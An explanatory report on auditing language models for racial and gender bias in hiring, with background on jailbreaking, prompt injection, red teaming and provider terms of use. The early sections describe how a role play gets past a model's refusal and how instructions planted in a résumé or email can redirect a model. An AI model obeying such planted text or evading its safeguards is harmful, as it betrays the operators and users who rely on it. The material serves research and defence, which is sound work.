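# Prompt Injection, Jailbreaking and Discrimination Audits: Bias Research That May Breach AI Terms of Use

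## The research methods and the contracts they run into

Bias research on artificial intelligence (AI) examines whether a system treats people differently because of race, sex or another protected trait. Much of this work uses prompts, the inputs a language model responds to. Some are adversarial prompts, which researchers write to make the model behave against the intentions of its developer or the business that deployed it. The leading AI services forbid many such prompts in the contracts their customers accept, and the ban applies to researchers too. A researcher who breaks the contract can lose the account the research depends on.

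Suppose a sociologist pays for access to a commercial language model to test whether it judges job applicants by race. She sends it pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and asks for a score. The model declines to score people, so she wraps the request in a role play, which gets past the refusal, and finds that the two sets of names receive different scores. She has now broken the provider's rule against evading its safeguards, and the provider may close her account. This case is hypothetical, but the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), which answered a petition to exempt AI bias research from part of copyright law, describes both tests for racial and gender discrimination and accounts whose terms prohibit bypassing safety mechanisms. The suspensions it discusses, however, arose from tests of jailbreaks and of copied images, not from bias research.

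### Telling the methods apart

The methods differ in whose intentions the input defies and in what the test measures. The input may defy the intentions of the model's maker, those of an operator (a business that builds a product on a model and gives the model its own instructions), or no one's. The test may check for a single unsafe output or measure a difference between groups.

| Method | What the tester does | Whose intention the input defies | What the test measures |
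|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt engineering | Words the input so that the model gives the kind of answer wanted | Nobody's | Nothing by itself; it makes answers usable |
| Discrimination audit | Changes only a protected trait, such as race or sex, and compares the system's decisions | Nobody's, as a rule | A difference between groups |
| Jailbreaking | Prompts a model to produce output that its safeguards should prevent | The model maker's | Whether the unsafe output appears |
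| Prompt injection | Places instructions in text that the model reads, so that it follows them instead of the operator's | The operator's | Whether the model obeys the planted instructions |
| Red teaming | Acts as an adversary would, in order to find flaws | Depends on the technique | Any flaw, bias included |

An audit does not need adversarial prompts. The sociologist's first batch of applications did not go against anyone's intentions, since an employer might send the same request in the normal course of work, and asking for a bare number instead of a paragraph is ordinary prompt engineering. A score of six out of ten for one applicant is innocuous by itself; the discrimination is visible only in comparison with the eight that the same application received under another name. A safeguard that inspects answers one at a time would therefore miss it, as would a study that looks for individual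 forbidden outputs.

In jailbreaking research, by contrast, a single answer is the finding. *Jailbroken* (2023) describes attacks that draw out behavior a model was trained to avoid, such as producing harmful content or leaking personal data. The methods range from elaborate role play to subtler ways of subverting the safety training. Other attacks append strings of seemingly random text to a request. Most of this work has nothing to do with bias. One study in the Copyright Office's record, by Xinyue Shen and colleagues, tried jailbreak prompts on thirteen forbidden topics taken from OpenAI's usage policy, including malware, fraud, pornography, political lobbying and health advice. Hate speech was the topic closest to bias, but writing offensive text about a group is different from making worse decisions about its members. Thirteen topics from one company's policy do not show the full range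 of what people attempt, but the Office also observed that the researchers' techniques hardly varied with the topic. A bias researcher who borrows those techniques is therefore sending prompts similar in form to the ones people use to extract advice on fraud.

Whether a prompt counts as a jailbreak depends on what the model's maker intended, which can be disputed. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its model Claude Fable 5, apparently because of a reported jailbreak. Willison (2026) collected accounts of the episode in *15 posts tagged "jailbreaking"*. Experts had reportedly induced the model to find and repair software flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the government's report, thought the model was doing what Anthropic had built it to do, in which case it had not been jailbroken.

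*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" on September 12, 2022, for an attack that Riley Goodside had publicized the day before. Goodside had asked OpenAI's GPT-3 model to translate a passage that contained instructions, and the model followed those instructions instead of translating them. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, recognized the flaw from SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types a database command into a form and the database runs it. That attack works when careless programmers join database commands to whatever the visitor types. Developers building products with language models were similarly joining their own instructions and a user's text into one string.

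Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, but by April 2023 he thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, on their current architecture. A model receives its whole input as one sequence of numbers, and labels marking the source of each passage don't force the model to treat the passages differently. Research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which Willison summarized in June 2026, suggests that models rely more on a passage's style than on its label. When the researchers rewrote planted text to look less like the format a model expects of privileged text, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 61% to 10%.

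People soon began to use "prompt injection" for jailbreaking as well, and in March 2024 Willison published a correction, now part of his series *Prompt injection* (2025). He wrote that jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection attacks an application built on top of one, and requires that someone has combined trusted and untrusted text. He cared about the difference because a jailbreak most often leads to an embarrassing screenshot, whereas an injected instruction in an email could make a digital assistant forward its owner's private messages to a stranger.

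The correction has not prevailed. Pillar Security's *The Terminology Problem Causing Security Teams Real Risks* points out that two standard catalogs of AI attacks, OWASP's list for language models and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* mentions the two together in its summary of a ruling that dealt with jailbreak prompts. This is partly excusable. Willison himself concedes a large overlap, since many products keep part of their safety rules in instructions joined to the user's text, and an input that overrides those instructions is both an injection and a jailbreak.

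The distinction still matters for bias research because it identifies who has cause to complain. A sociologist who jailbreaks a model on her own account is testing the maker's safeguards under the maker's contract. If she instead hides instructions in a résumé and sends it to an employer's screening software, she interferes with a third party's hiring, perhaps while real applicants are in the queue. Daniel Feldman has demonstrated an injection of roughly this kind with an image of a résumé. Such a test shows whether planted text can sway the system. To find out whether the system treats black and white applicants alike, the researcher would also have to vary the applicant's race and compare the results.

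Red teaming is the loosest of the terms. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, note that in computer security a red team is a group authorized to imitate an attack on an organization. In AI, the term has come to include outsiders who test a released product and may have no one's consent. Good faith is supposed to stand in for consent, meaning that the tester looks for flaws so that someone can correct them and works in a way designed to avoid harm. The US Department of Justice defined good-faith research in 2022 with security flaws in mind, and Longpre and colleagues extend the definition to any unwanted behavior that a company's usage policy would normally disallow. This wider definition covers bias. However, a provider that sees only the prompts, and not the tester's purpose, may have trouble recognizing good faith.

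### What a prompt has to get past

A guardrail is any measure meant to stop unwanted output, and the Copyright Office sorts guardrails into three kinds. External filters are separate programs that intercept prompts before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user. They range from lists of banned words to a second language model that checks whether a text breaks the rules. Hidden instructions, often called system prompts, are text that the provider adds to the user's input to direct the model's behavior. Alignment training adjusts the model's internal parameters so that it is less likely to write objectionable text.

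All three sometimes let harmful content through and block harmless requests. In one study that the Office cites, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even though nobody was attacking them. In tests on a sample of 200 requests, a toolkit from the chipmaker Nvidia blocked 97 to 99% of harmful requests and 2 to 5% of helpful ones. A forbidden answer therefore doesn't prove that the user attacked the system.

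These errors matter because an auditor seldom knows which guardrail she has hit. Longpre and colleagues observe that an outsider cannot easily tell whether a filter caught the input, the model declined, or the user interface cut the answer short. If the sociologist's applications with one set of names draw more refusals than the others, she has found unequal treatment by the product, but she cannot say which part of the product caused it.

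A jailbreak prompt goes through the same channel as every other prompt, so sending one is not a break-in in the way that using a stolen password is. The Copyright Office saw no sign that the system processes it differently. In the Office's analysis, the consequences for the sender come from how the provider reads its contract.

### The contract and the account

That contract usually consists of at least two documents. Users accept the terms of service when they open an account. The usage policy lists the uses the provider forbids, and it generally goes beyond what the law prohibits, so a lawful request can still breach the contract. Longpre and colleagues explain that violating the usage policy also violates the terms of service, and that the company can respond by terminating the account or taking legal action.

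Terms of service also authorize the user to use the software in the first place, according to the Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024). The council argued for the copyright exemption alongside a group of academics. Providers often restrict access when a user breaks the terms. Besides the loss of an account, the council's letter lists blocked prompts, blocked answers, limits on how much an account may send, and limits on which outputs a researcher may see. Some of these can obstruct an audit that contains no adversarial prompts. An audit may need thousands of nearly identical requests, and a cap on volume applies to them regardless of their wording.

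The provider has this power because the model runs on its servers and users usually reach it through an account. Longpre and colleagues contrast this with older technologies such as search engines, which anyone can use without signing up, and the many social media platforms where posts are open to view. A chatbot's answers are visible only to the person who asked, so an outsider who wants to study them has to generate them on an account that the company can close. Even an auditor in good standing depends on the company in other ways. Academic researchers told the Copyright Office that providers may change a model without notice in the middle of a test, withdraw it, or decline to disclose which model a product uses.

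None of this applies to an open-weight model, which a researcher can download and run on her own machines. She has no account that a company could close, and the version she tests stays the same as long as she keeps the files. The Copyright Office quotes Longpre and colleagues as saying that independent evaluation has concentrated on Meta's open models for this reason.

This freedom has a drawback, since researchers would rather test the systems that millions of people already use, and downloaded files contain only part of such a system. The files preserve the effects of training. Willison notes, for example, that Meta's Llama 2 resists potentially harmful requests even without a system prompt. But a provider's external filters and hidden instructions remain on its servers, and either may change how the finished product treats an applicant. The sociologist could run her whole experiment on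 an open-weight model without risk to any account, but she still would not know how the hosted model scores the same applications.

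## How a discrimination audit of an AI system works

Researchers used discrimination audits long before language models existed. Since 1977, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development has periodically sent pairs of people, one white and one from a minority, to ask about the same home, and compared how agents treated them. Economists have run similar tests using job applications from fictitious people. Audits of language models take their logic from these experiments and share some of their weaknesses.

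### Testers and invented applicants

*Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) describes the fourth national housing study, which comprised more than 8,000 tests in 28 metropolitan areas. In each test, two people of the same sex and similar age contacted a landlord or agent about a recently advertised home. Both claimed finances that plainly qualified them for it, and each separately recorded what happened. Agents seldom refused anyone an appointment, but black renters heard of 11.4% fewer available units than equally qualified white renters, and black homebuyers heard of 17% fewer than equally qualified white homebuyers.

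A single pair of testers proves little. In one test, an agent showed a white man two apartments, and two hours later the same office told his Hispanic partner that nothing was available, but someone might have rented them in the meantime. Turner and colleagues therefore take the share of tests in which the white tester did better and subtract the share in which the minority tester did better, which should cancel out random differences. It also removes any real favoritism toward minorities, so they treat the result as a lower bound on discrimination.

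In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) tested employers with invented résumés instead of actors. Earlier researchers had sent pairs of actors to job interviews, and critics objected that training could not make two people identical. The actors also knew the purpose of the study and might unwittingly act in ways that produced the expected result. Résumés avoid both problems. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 résumés bearing randomly assigned names. They gave the applicants made-up addresses and voice mailboxes, and counted the employers who called. Résumés with white-sounding names drew a response 9.65% of the time, and those with black-sounding names 6.45%. Closing that gap would have taken about eight more years of work experience.

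Both experiments depend on deceiving people. An agent who knew that his visitors were testers would presumably treat them alike, and ordinary house hunters can't compare their treatment because they never learn what the agent offered anyone else. The tests also take up landlords' and recruiters' time. An audit of a language model still needs invented applicants, because the model has to receive something that looks like a real application, but no employer has to read it.

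### From a decision to a comparison

An auditor first chooses a decision that an employer might actually give to a model. She can ask for a yes or no on each applicant, a score, a salary estimate, or a choice between two candidates, and the form of the question affects the result. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs, using six forms of the question. Numerical scores generally reflected real differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail verdicts did, while choices between candidates depended on which one was presented first.

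That last effect can be very large. *Fragile preferences* found that when OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini compared a man with a woman, it chose the woman 54.8% of the time, but it chose the candidate in its preferred position 92.8% of the time. An auditor who always listed the women first could mistake the effect of position for an effect of sex, so auditors have to shuffle or swap the order.

The auditor next prepares the applications, which must be alike in everything except group membership. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, generated pairs of candidates with the same schooling, work history, age and sex, and gave one a distinctively black name and the other a distinctively white one. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, instead assigned experience, education, skills and names at random to about 361,000 résumés. Individual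 résumés need not match, because in so large a sample the groups have nearly the same qualifications on average.

Auditors usually signal group membership with a name, which they have to choose carefully. Bertrand and Mullainathan took names from Massachusetts birth certificates, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each one. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively black in the records but which many people did not recognize as black. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on four models in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, signaling race through names, memberships and languages and asking the models to identify the group. The models recognized the Arab, Asian, black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the white ones 8%, mostly because the models answered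 that they could not tell. Without such a check, an auditor who finds no bias cannot rule out that the model did not recognize the group.

She also has to repeat the test. Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, so the same application can pass once and fail the next time. Gao and colleagues set this randomness to zero. Another option is to send identical applications several times and measure how often the answer changes when the name does not. Any effect of the name has to stand out from this random variation.

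### A worked example

Suppose the sociologist builds 1,000 pairs of résumés. In each pair one version carries a name associated with group A and the other a name associated with group B. She submits all 2,000 résumés separately, asks the model each time whether to recommend the candidate for an interview, and gets these results:

| | Recommends the B version | Rejects the B version | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
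| **Recommends the A version** | 400 | 90 | 490 |
| **Rejects the A version** | 50 | 460 | 510 |
| **Total** | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

The model recommends 49% of the A versions and 45% of the B versions. The effect size is four percentage points, but she cannot tell from that figure alone whether chance could have produced the gap.

For that she looks only at the 140 pairs in which the two versions fared differently. The other 860 pairs contain no information about which group the model favors. If the names made no difference, each of the 140 pairs would be like the toss of a fair coin, and she would expect about 70 to favor A and 70 to favor B. Instead, 90 favor A and 50 favor B. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, measures this imbalance. With *b* for the pairs that favor A and *c* for those that favor B:

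χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (90 − 50)² / 140 = 11.4

The p-value is about 0.0007, meaning that if the names had no effect on the model's output, an imbalance at least this large would appear in about seven audits out of 10,000. Gao and colleagues use a slightly stricter formula, which subtracts one from the difference before squaring it. It gives a statistic of 10.9 and a p-value of about 0.001, so the conclusion is the same.

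The audit is this sensitive because the résumés are matched. If the sociologist had ignored the pairs and compared 490 successes with 450 as if they came from two unrelated groups of 1,000 résumés each, the p-value would have been about 0.07. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so she would have reported no significant difference. Even with the pairs, the size of the gap is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points.

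The model would nonetheless pass the four-fifths rule, a common American test under which a selection process is suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. Here the ratio is 45 divided by 49, or 0.92. Group B's rate would have to fall below 39.2% for the model to fail.

McNemar's test is used to judge whether the names plausibly made any difference, and the four-fifths rule is used to judge whether one group's rate is much lower in proportion to the other's. That proportion depends heavily on how selective the process is. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a gap of only 3.2 percentage points, smaller than the sociologist's, but because few applicants of either race heard back, the ratio was 0.67 and would fail the four-fifths rule. Some tolerance is reasonable for real groups of applicants, since their qualifications may differ. The sociologist's pairs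 have identical qualifications, so a ratio of 0.92 does not rule out that the model treats the groups differently.

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US agencies adopted in 1978. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, that the guidelines embody an unconstitutional reading of that law. In December the commission approved a final rule rescinding them, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The vote was two to one, and TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026) notes that employers remain liable for disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice falls more heavily on one group. Before the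 vote, the National Law Review reported that the change was due to take effect in January 2027 and that the EEOC did not expect it to bind other agencies. Auditors may well keep using the ratio as a convention after it leaves the EEOC's rules.

If the sociologist tests more than one model, she needs a stricter threshold for statistical significance. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a fair model has a 5% chance of looking biased by accident. With fourteen fair models, the chance that at least one will look biased is about 51%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, so fourteen tests lower it to 0.0036. Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models for racial bias, and two of their results, for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, were significant before this correction but not after it. The sociologist's p-value of 0.0007 would still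 be significant after the correction.

Her small audit has already taken 2,000 queries. If she tried three wordings of the request and repeated each five times, she would need 30,000. Gao and colleagues sent 48,048 applications to each model for the racial comparison alone, and Keita and colleagues planned about 1.49 million requests. Researchers use a program to send this many queries.

### What recent audits have found

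The results conflict, sometimes even for nominally the same model. An and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 score their résumés from 0 to 100 for twenty entry-level jobs. Compared with white men, black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 points higher and black men 0.30 points lower. Differences this small matter only near a cutoff. If an employer accepted everyone with a score of at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. Compared with similar white men, black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass, and women 1.4 to 1.7 points more likely. The team later published the study in *PNAS Nexus* with four more models. Its VoxDev article, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models favored women and most marked down black men.

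Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no instead of a score, and GPT-3.5 favored men by 1.92 percentage points. It also favored white names by 2.12 points. Out of 24,024 pairs, it answered yes for only the white candidate in 953 and for only the black candidate in 443. That gap is somewhat larger than the 1.6 points found within employers in the field experiment on which they based their study, in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. Of the thirteen later models in the study, nine favored black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference.

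Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods first overcorrected the bias and then moved toward neutrality, but their sample contains only one model from 2023 to serve as a baseline. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, have better evidence about training because they compared ten models with versions of the same models that had learned only from raw text. Each model chose between pairs of candidates in 177 occupations, 70,800 times in all. The twenty fully trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. Human employers in earlier field experiments gave black applicants 32% fewer positive responses and disabled applicants 41% fewer.

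In the ten comparisons, the additional training multiplied the advantages of women and black candidates roughly fivefold. The increase is less dramatic than it sounds, since the raw versions hardly responded to qualifications either and appeared fair partly because their choices were close to random. Once training had taught the models to tell candidates apart, nearly everything on the résumé counted for more, including qualifications. This general increase does not explain why disability alone became a greater disadvantage. Wang and colleagues point to the one model family whose training data they could inspect, where examples advocating equality mentioned disability less often than race or gender.

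In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed how easily an audit can miss a bias. Models that they had instructed not to discriminate showed almost no bias in a simple test. When they kept the instruction but added details that a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favor of black and female candidates. The gaps persisted even after they deleted the language about diversity taken from the careers page of Meta, one of the companies they used.

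The pattern was hard to predict. With Meta's description in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning first, but it returned when the prompt told them to be selective. The reasoning did not help in finding the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's race or sex was changed, and its explanations never mentioned either.

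Other studies found the opposite gender bias, or no clear bias. Keita and colleagues produced twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models, in the role of a recruiter or a senior personnel expert, to estimate a salary. The male version received the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1% to 3%. But the versions also differed in their adjectives, with men described as "decisive" and women as "empathetic." When the team separated the two influences in a smaller test of four models, the masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations, while the male name, title and pronouns alone raised it in only four. Roy and colleagues, who changed only the names, found little or no bias by race, ethnicity or Indian caste in the four models they tested.

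Differences in the models' tasks seem to explain some of the disagreement. In *What's in a Name?* (2024), Salinas, Haim and Nyarko asked models for advice about named people, such as how to negotiate the price of a car, and names associated with black women drew the least favorable answers. In An and colleagues' scoring test, black women received the highest scores. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan tested models that convert texts into lists of numbers, rather than writing answers, and rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. According to a summary from Brookings, white-associated names were favored in 85.1% of these tests and black-associated names in 8.6%. These percentages show how often one group was favored, not by how much, so they are not comparable with a gap in callback rates.

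The most consistent finding is that chat models tend to favor women when they score or select applicants. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) summarizes work by David Rozado, who found this in nearly all of 22 models across 70 professions. The direction of racial bias varies too much by model and task to generalize. All of these results become outdated quickly. Even the study by Keita and colleagues, published in November 2026, included GPT-3.5, and the newest model in Gao and colleagues' sample dates from April.

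### Where the measurement can mislead

Keita and colleagues note that a name suggests education, income and citizenship as well as race, so a model that gives the name Lakisha a lower rating may be responding to the social class it suggests. To address this objection, Bertrand and Mullainathan compared the names in their experiment by the education of the mothers who chose them, and found little connection with the callback rate. This suggests that employers in 2001 were not reacting to class, but it does not settle the question for language models. Models also split text into fragments, and a rare name may be split into more fragments than a common one, which can affect the answer regardless of what the name means.

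Auditors have tried signals other than names, each with a drawback. Wang and colleagues stated race, sex and disability in a block of personal information, which removes the ambiguity of a name but draws more attention to the traits. Karvonen and Marks removed names and added a college affiliation, comparing two historically black institutions, Howard and Morehouse, with Georgetown and Emory. These colleges may also differ in prestige. To check that race was involved, Karvonen and Marks identified the pattern of activity inside the model that corresponds to race and neutralized it, and the gap shrank. Outsiders can run this check only on open-weight models.

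Wording is a second source of error. A company description or a demand for selectivity in the prompt can create a gap, so a result from one prompt reflects that prompt as much as the model. Keita and colleagues recalculated their salary gap under 48 sets of analytical choices and found it every time, but this kind of check cannot show how the model would respond to other prompts. An auditor who tries many prompts and reports only the most striking result needs to correct for those comparisons too.

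Even a sound audit measures only a model's answers, not hiring outcomes. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged a similar limit in their own study, which counted calls from employers, not job offers or wages. A language model's answers are further removed from hiring than those calls, because the employer decides where to set the cutoff, may add its own instructions, and may have a recruiter read the applications afterward. The recruiter is not a reliable safeguard, however. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's biased recommendations changed reviewers' decisions, and *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) draws on similar evidence. Depending on the workplace, the same four-point gap in the model's answers could disappear or grow before anyone is hired.

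Some audits discard refusals or try to avoid them. Gao and colleagues excluded any answer that contained neither "yes" nor "no." Wang and colleagues left out candidates without a high school diploma, because a model might take them for minors and decline to evaluate them. Both choices are sensible, but an auditor who discards refusals may also discard part of the unequal treatment she is trying to measure. If a model refuses to judge anyone, she has nothing to compare unless she finds a way around the refusal.

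## Why bias researchers use adversarial prompts

Developers train language models to decline questions that invite stereotypes or to give a careful standard answer. A model with this training may still treat groups differently when a question doesn't look sensitive. Researchers can test for this by asking indirectly, which usually requires no adversarial prompt, or by using adversarial prompts to try to get past the safeguards.

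### Refusals as missing data

Suppose the sociologist asks a model 1,000 direct questions, such as which of two nationalities is more honest. The model refuses 700 of them, and 18 of its 300 answers are stereotyped. If she discards the refusals, she reports a rate of 6%. If she counts them as fair answers, she reports 1.8%. Either way, she does not know how often the model would have given a stereotyped answer if it had answered every question. That rate could be anywhere from 1.8%, if none of the 700 missing answers would have been stereotyped, to 71.8% (718 out of 1,000), if all of them would have been.

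She cannot assume that the missing answers would have resembled the others. Safety training presumably makes a model refuse the questions most likely to draw out a stereotype. If so, her 300 answers come from the questions least likely to reveal bias.

*Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) criticizes fairness benchmarks for counting refusals in the model's favor, but one of its examples is weaker than it looks. It gives a 98% refusal rate for OpenAI's GPT-4 on the BBQ benchmark, citing *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). That paper reported that GPT-4 chose "not enough info" on 98% of the questions that lacked the information needed to answer them, which was the correct choice. An auditor therefore has to separate correct abstentions from refusals before examining what the refusals hide.

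Refusals can also be a form of unequal treatment. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) gave three small open-weight models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions, in situations such as renting a room or looking after children. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. When the prompts asked what action to take, it refused 58 about North Koreans and 33 about Americans. The other two models did not refuse any prompts.

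The team then ran the refusals through seven automated bias detectors, and none identified the gap. Several rated a polite refusal as unbiased, so including the refusals made the treatment of North Koreans look better. One detector, a list of hateful words, registered a difference, but only because the list contained "can," which matched every "I can't." Each detector assesses one response at a time, and the gap appears only when groups are compared. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in the answers. Auditors can do this without adversarial prompts, provided they keep the refusals.

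Recent commercial models show a similar problem. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, had models guess which of two urns a colored chip came from, using another participant's report of the color of a second chip. The model had to rate this participant's reliability from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant that the report carried no information. Only the description of the participant changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on high reasoning, gave exactly 0.5 to 46% of participants described as black and 9% of those described as white. Its other ratings averaged 0.85 for black participants and 0.81 for white participants, so an auditor who discarded the 0.5 ratings would conclude that the model slightly favored black participants. With those ratings included, the average was 0.69 for black participants and 0.78 for white participants.

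The pattern varied by model. Claude Opus 5 never set a report aside, and GPT-5.6 Terra, a larger OpenAI model, did so more often for white participants. With Claude Fable 5.1, a safety filter blocked 66% of the sessions about black participants and 41% of those about white ones before the model could answer. Telling Luna to treat the description as irrelevant did not help. When Arnold and colleagues tried this, Luna set aside between 63% and 93% of the reports from every group, including participants with no description.

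Missing answers are sometimes less of a problem than they are for the sociologist. Arnold and colleagues calculated how much higher Luna's trust ratings could be for black participants under the least and most favorable assumptions about the missing ratings, and the range was 0.01 to 0.09. It is narrow because it covers only the cases that the model would have assessed whichever description it was given. The sociologist wants to know about all 1,000 questions, so she needs answers to some of the 700 that the model refused.

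### Asking indirectly

Bai and colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair social groups with other concepts. Instead of measuring reaction times, they gave models a list of words and asked them to write one of two group labels beside each. In one run, GPT-4 wrote "girl" beside five of seven humanities subjects and "boy" beside five of seven science subjects. The bias score adds the two stereotyped shares and subtracts one:

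5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A score of 0 means no stereotyped pattern, 1 means a complete one, and −1 means its exact reverse. In another run, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black," for a score of 1.

The team tested eight models, four from OpenAI and Anthropic and four with open weights, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average the models showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, most strongly for race. The models never refused the word task.

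In a second test, the models made decisions. GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then recommended who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop, although it overwhelmingly rejected the blunt statement that women are bad at managing people. The models refused about 20% of these decision tests. The bias was weaker than in the word task, and it shrank further when GPT-4 assessed one person at a time instead of two.

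The word task matters because its scores are connected with decisions. When Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do both tasks in succession, a one-point rise in the word score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. But one point is half the scale, and they acknowledge that they based the decision task on the word lists, so the connection may be looser in realistic work.

Follow-up studies reproduced the basic result. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* applied the word task to medical subjects and found an average score of 0.38, and race had the highest score at 0.61. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) tested seven models and found that they showed no bias when asked directly. In most categories, however, they paired "transgender" with negative words and "cisgender" with positive ones, in both English and Spanish.

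Newer models that reason before answering complicate the picture. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word task on fifteen stereotypes with reasoning on and off:

| Models | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
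| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI comparison is the least controlled because it compares two different models rather than the same model with and without reasoning. The Claude result is stronger evidence, and it means that a score from a model without reasoning may not describe the product people now use. But reasoning does not reliably make treatment more equal. In the urn experiment, the racial gap in how often Luna set reports aside grew from 21 to 39 percentage points with more reasoning.

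Indirect tasks have also avoided refusals from models that read images. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave models a picture as information about the user, then asked for something unrelated to the person, such as a story or an explanation of a term. Models including GPT-5 refused none of these requests but often refused prompts from earlier bias benchmarks.

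Indirect methods can also detect differences in answers that contain nothing offensive. Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026), in *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, analyzed 450,000 texts from fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5. Sexual violence was a prominent theme in GPT-2's texts about women but had disappeared by GPT-4. Over the same period, the variety of topics in texts about women fell from 91% to 58% of that in texts about men. Wyer and colleagues conclude that the discrimination changed form without shrinking. That seems too strong, since a narrow range of topics is surely a lesser harm than sexual violence, but a filter for offensive language would have missed the narrowing.

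### Dialect as a signal of race

The best-known indirect study of race, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), tested models without mentioning race to them. The researchers adapted a linguistics technique in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. They showed models tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, and in standard American English, then compared the traits, jobs and verdicts the models assigned to the writers. One set paired 2,019 African American English tweets with standard English translations so that only the dialect differed. The researchers tested twelve versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4.

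The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) reports that when researchers asked GPT-4 explicitly about African Americans, its strongest associations were words such as "passionate" and "intelligent." Its strongest associations with writers of tweets in African American English included "suspicious," "aggressive" and "ignorant." The models tested also matched these writers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 22.8% when it was in standard English.

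Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, whose training included human ratings of its answers. When prompts named African Americans, GPT-3.5's associations were much more favorable than GPT-3's. Its associations with the dialect hardly differed from GPT-3's and were not significantly worse. The researchers correctly conclude that this training widened the gap between open and hidden prejudice, but it did so by improving the open stereotypes.

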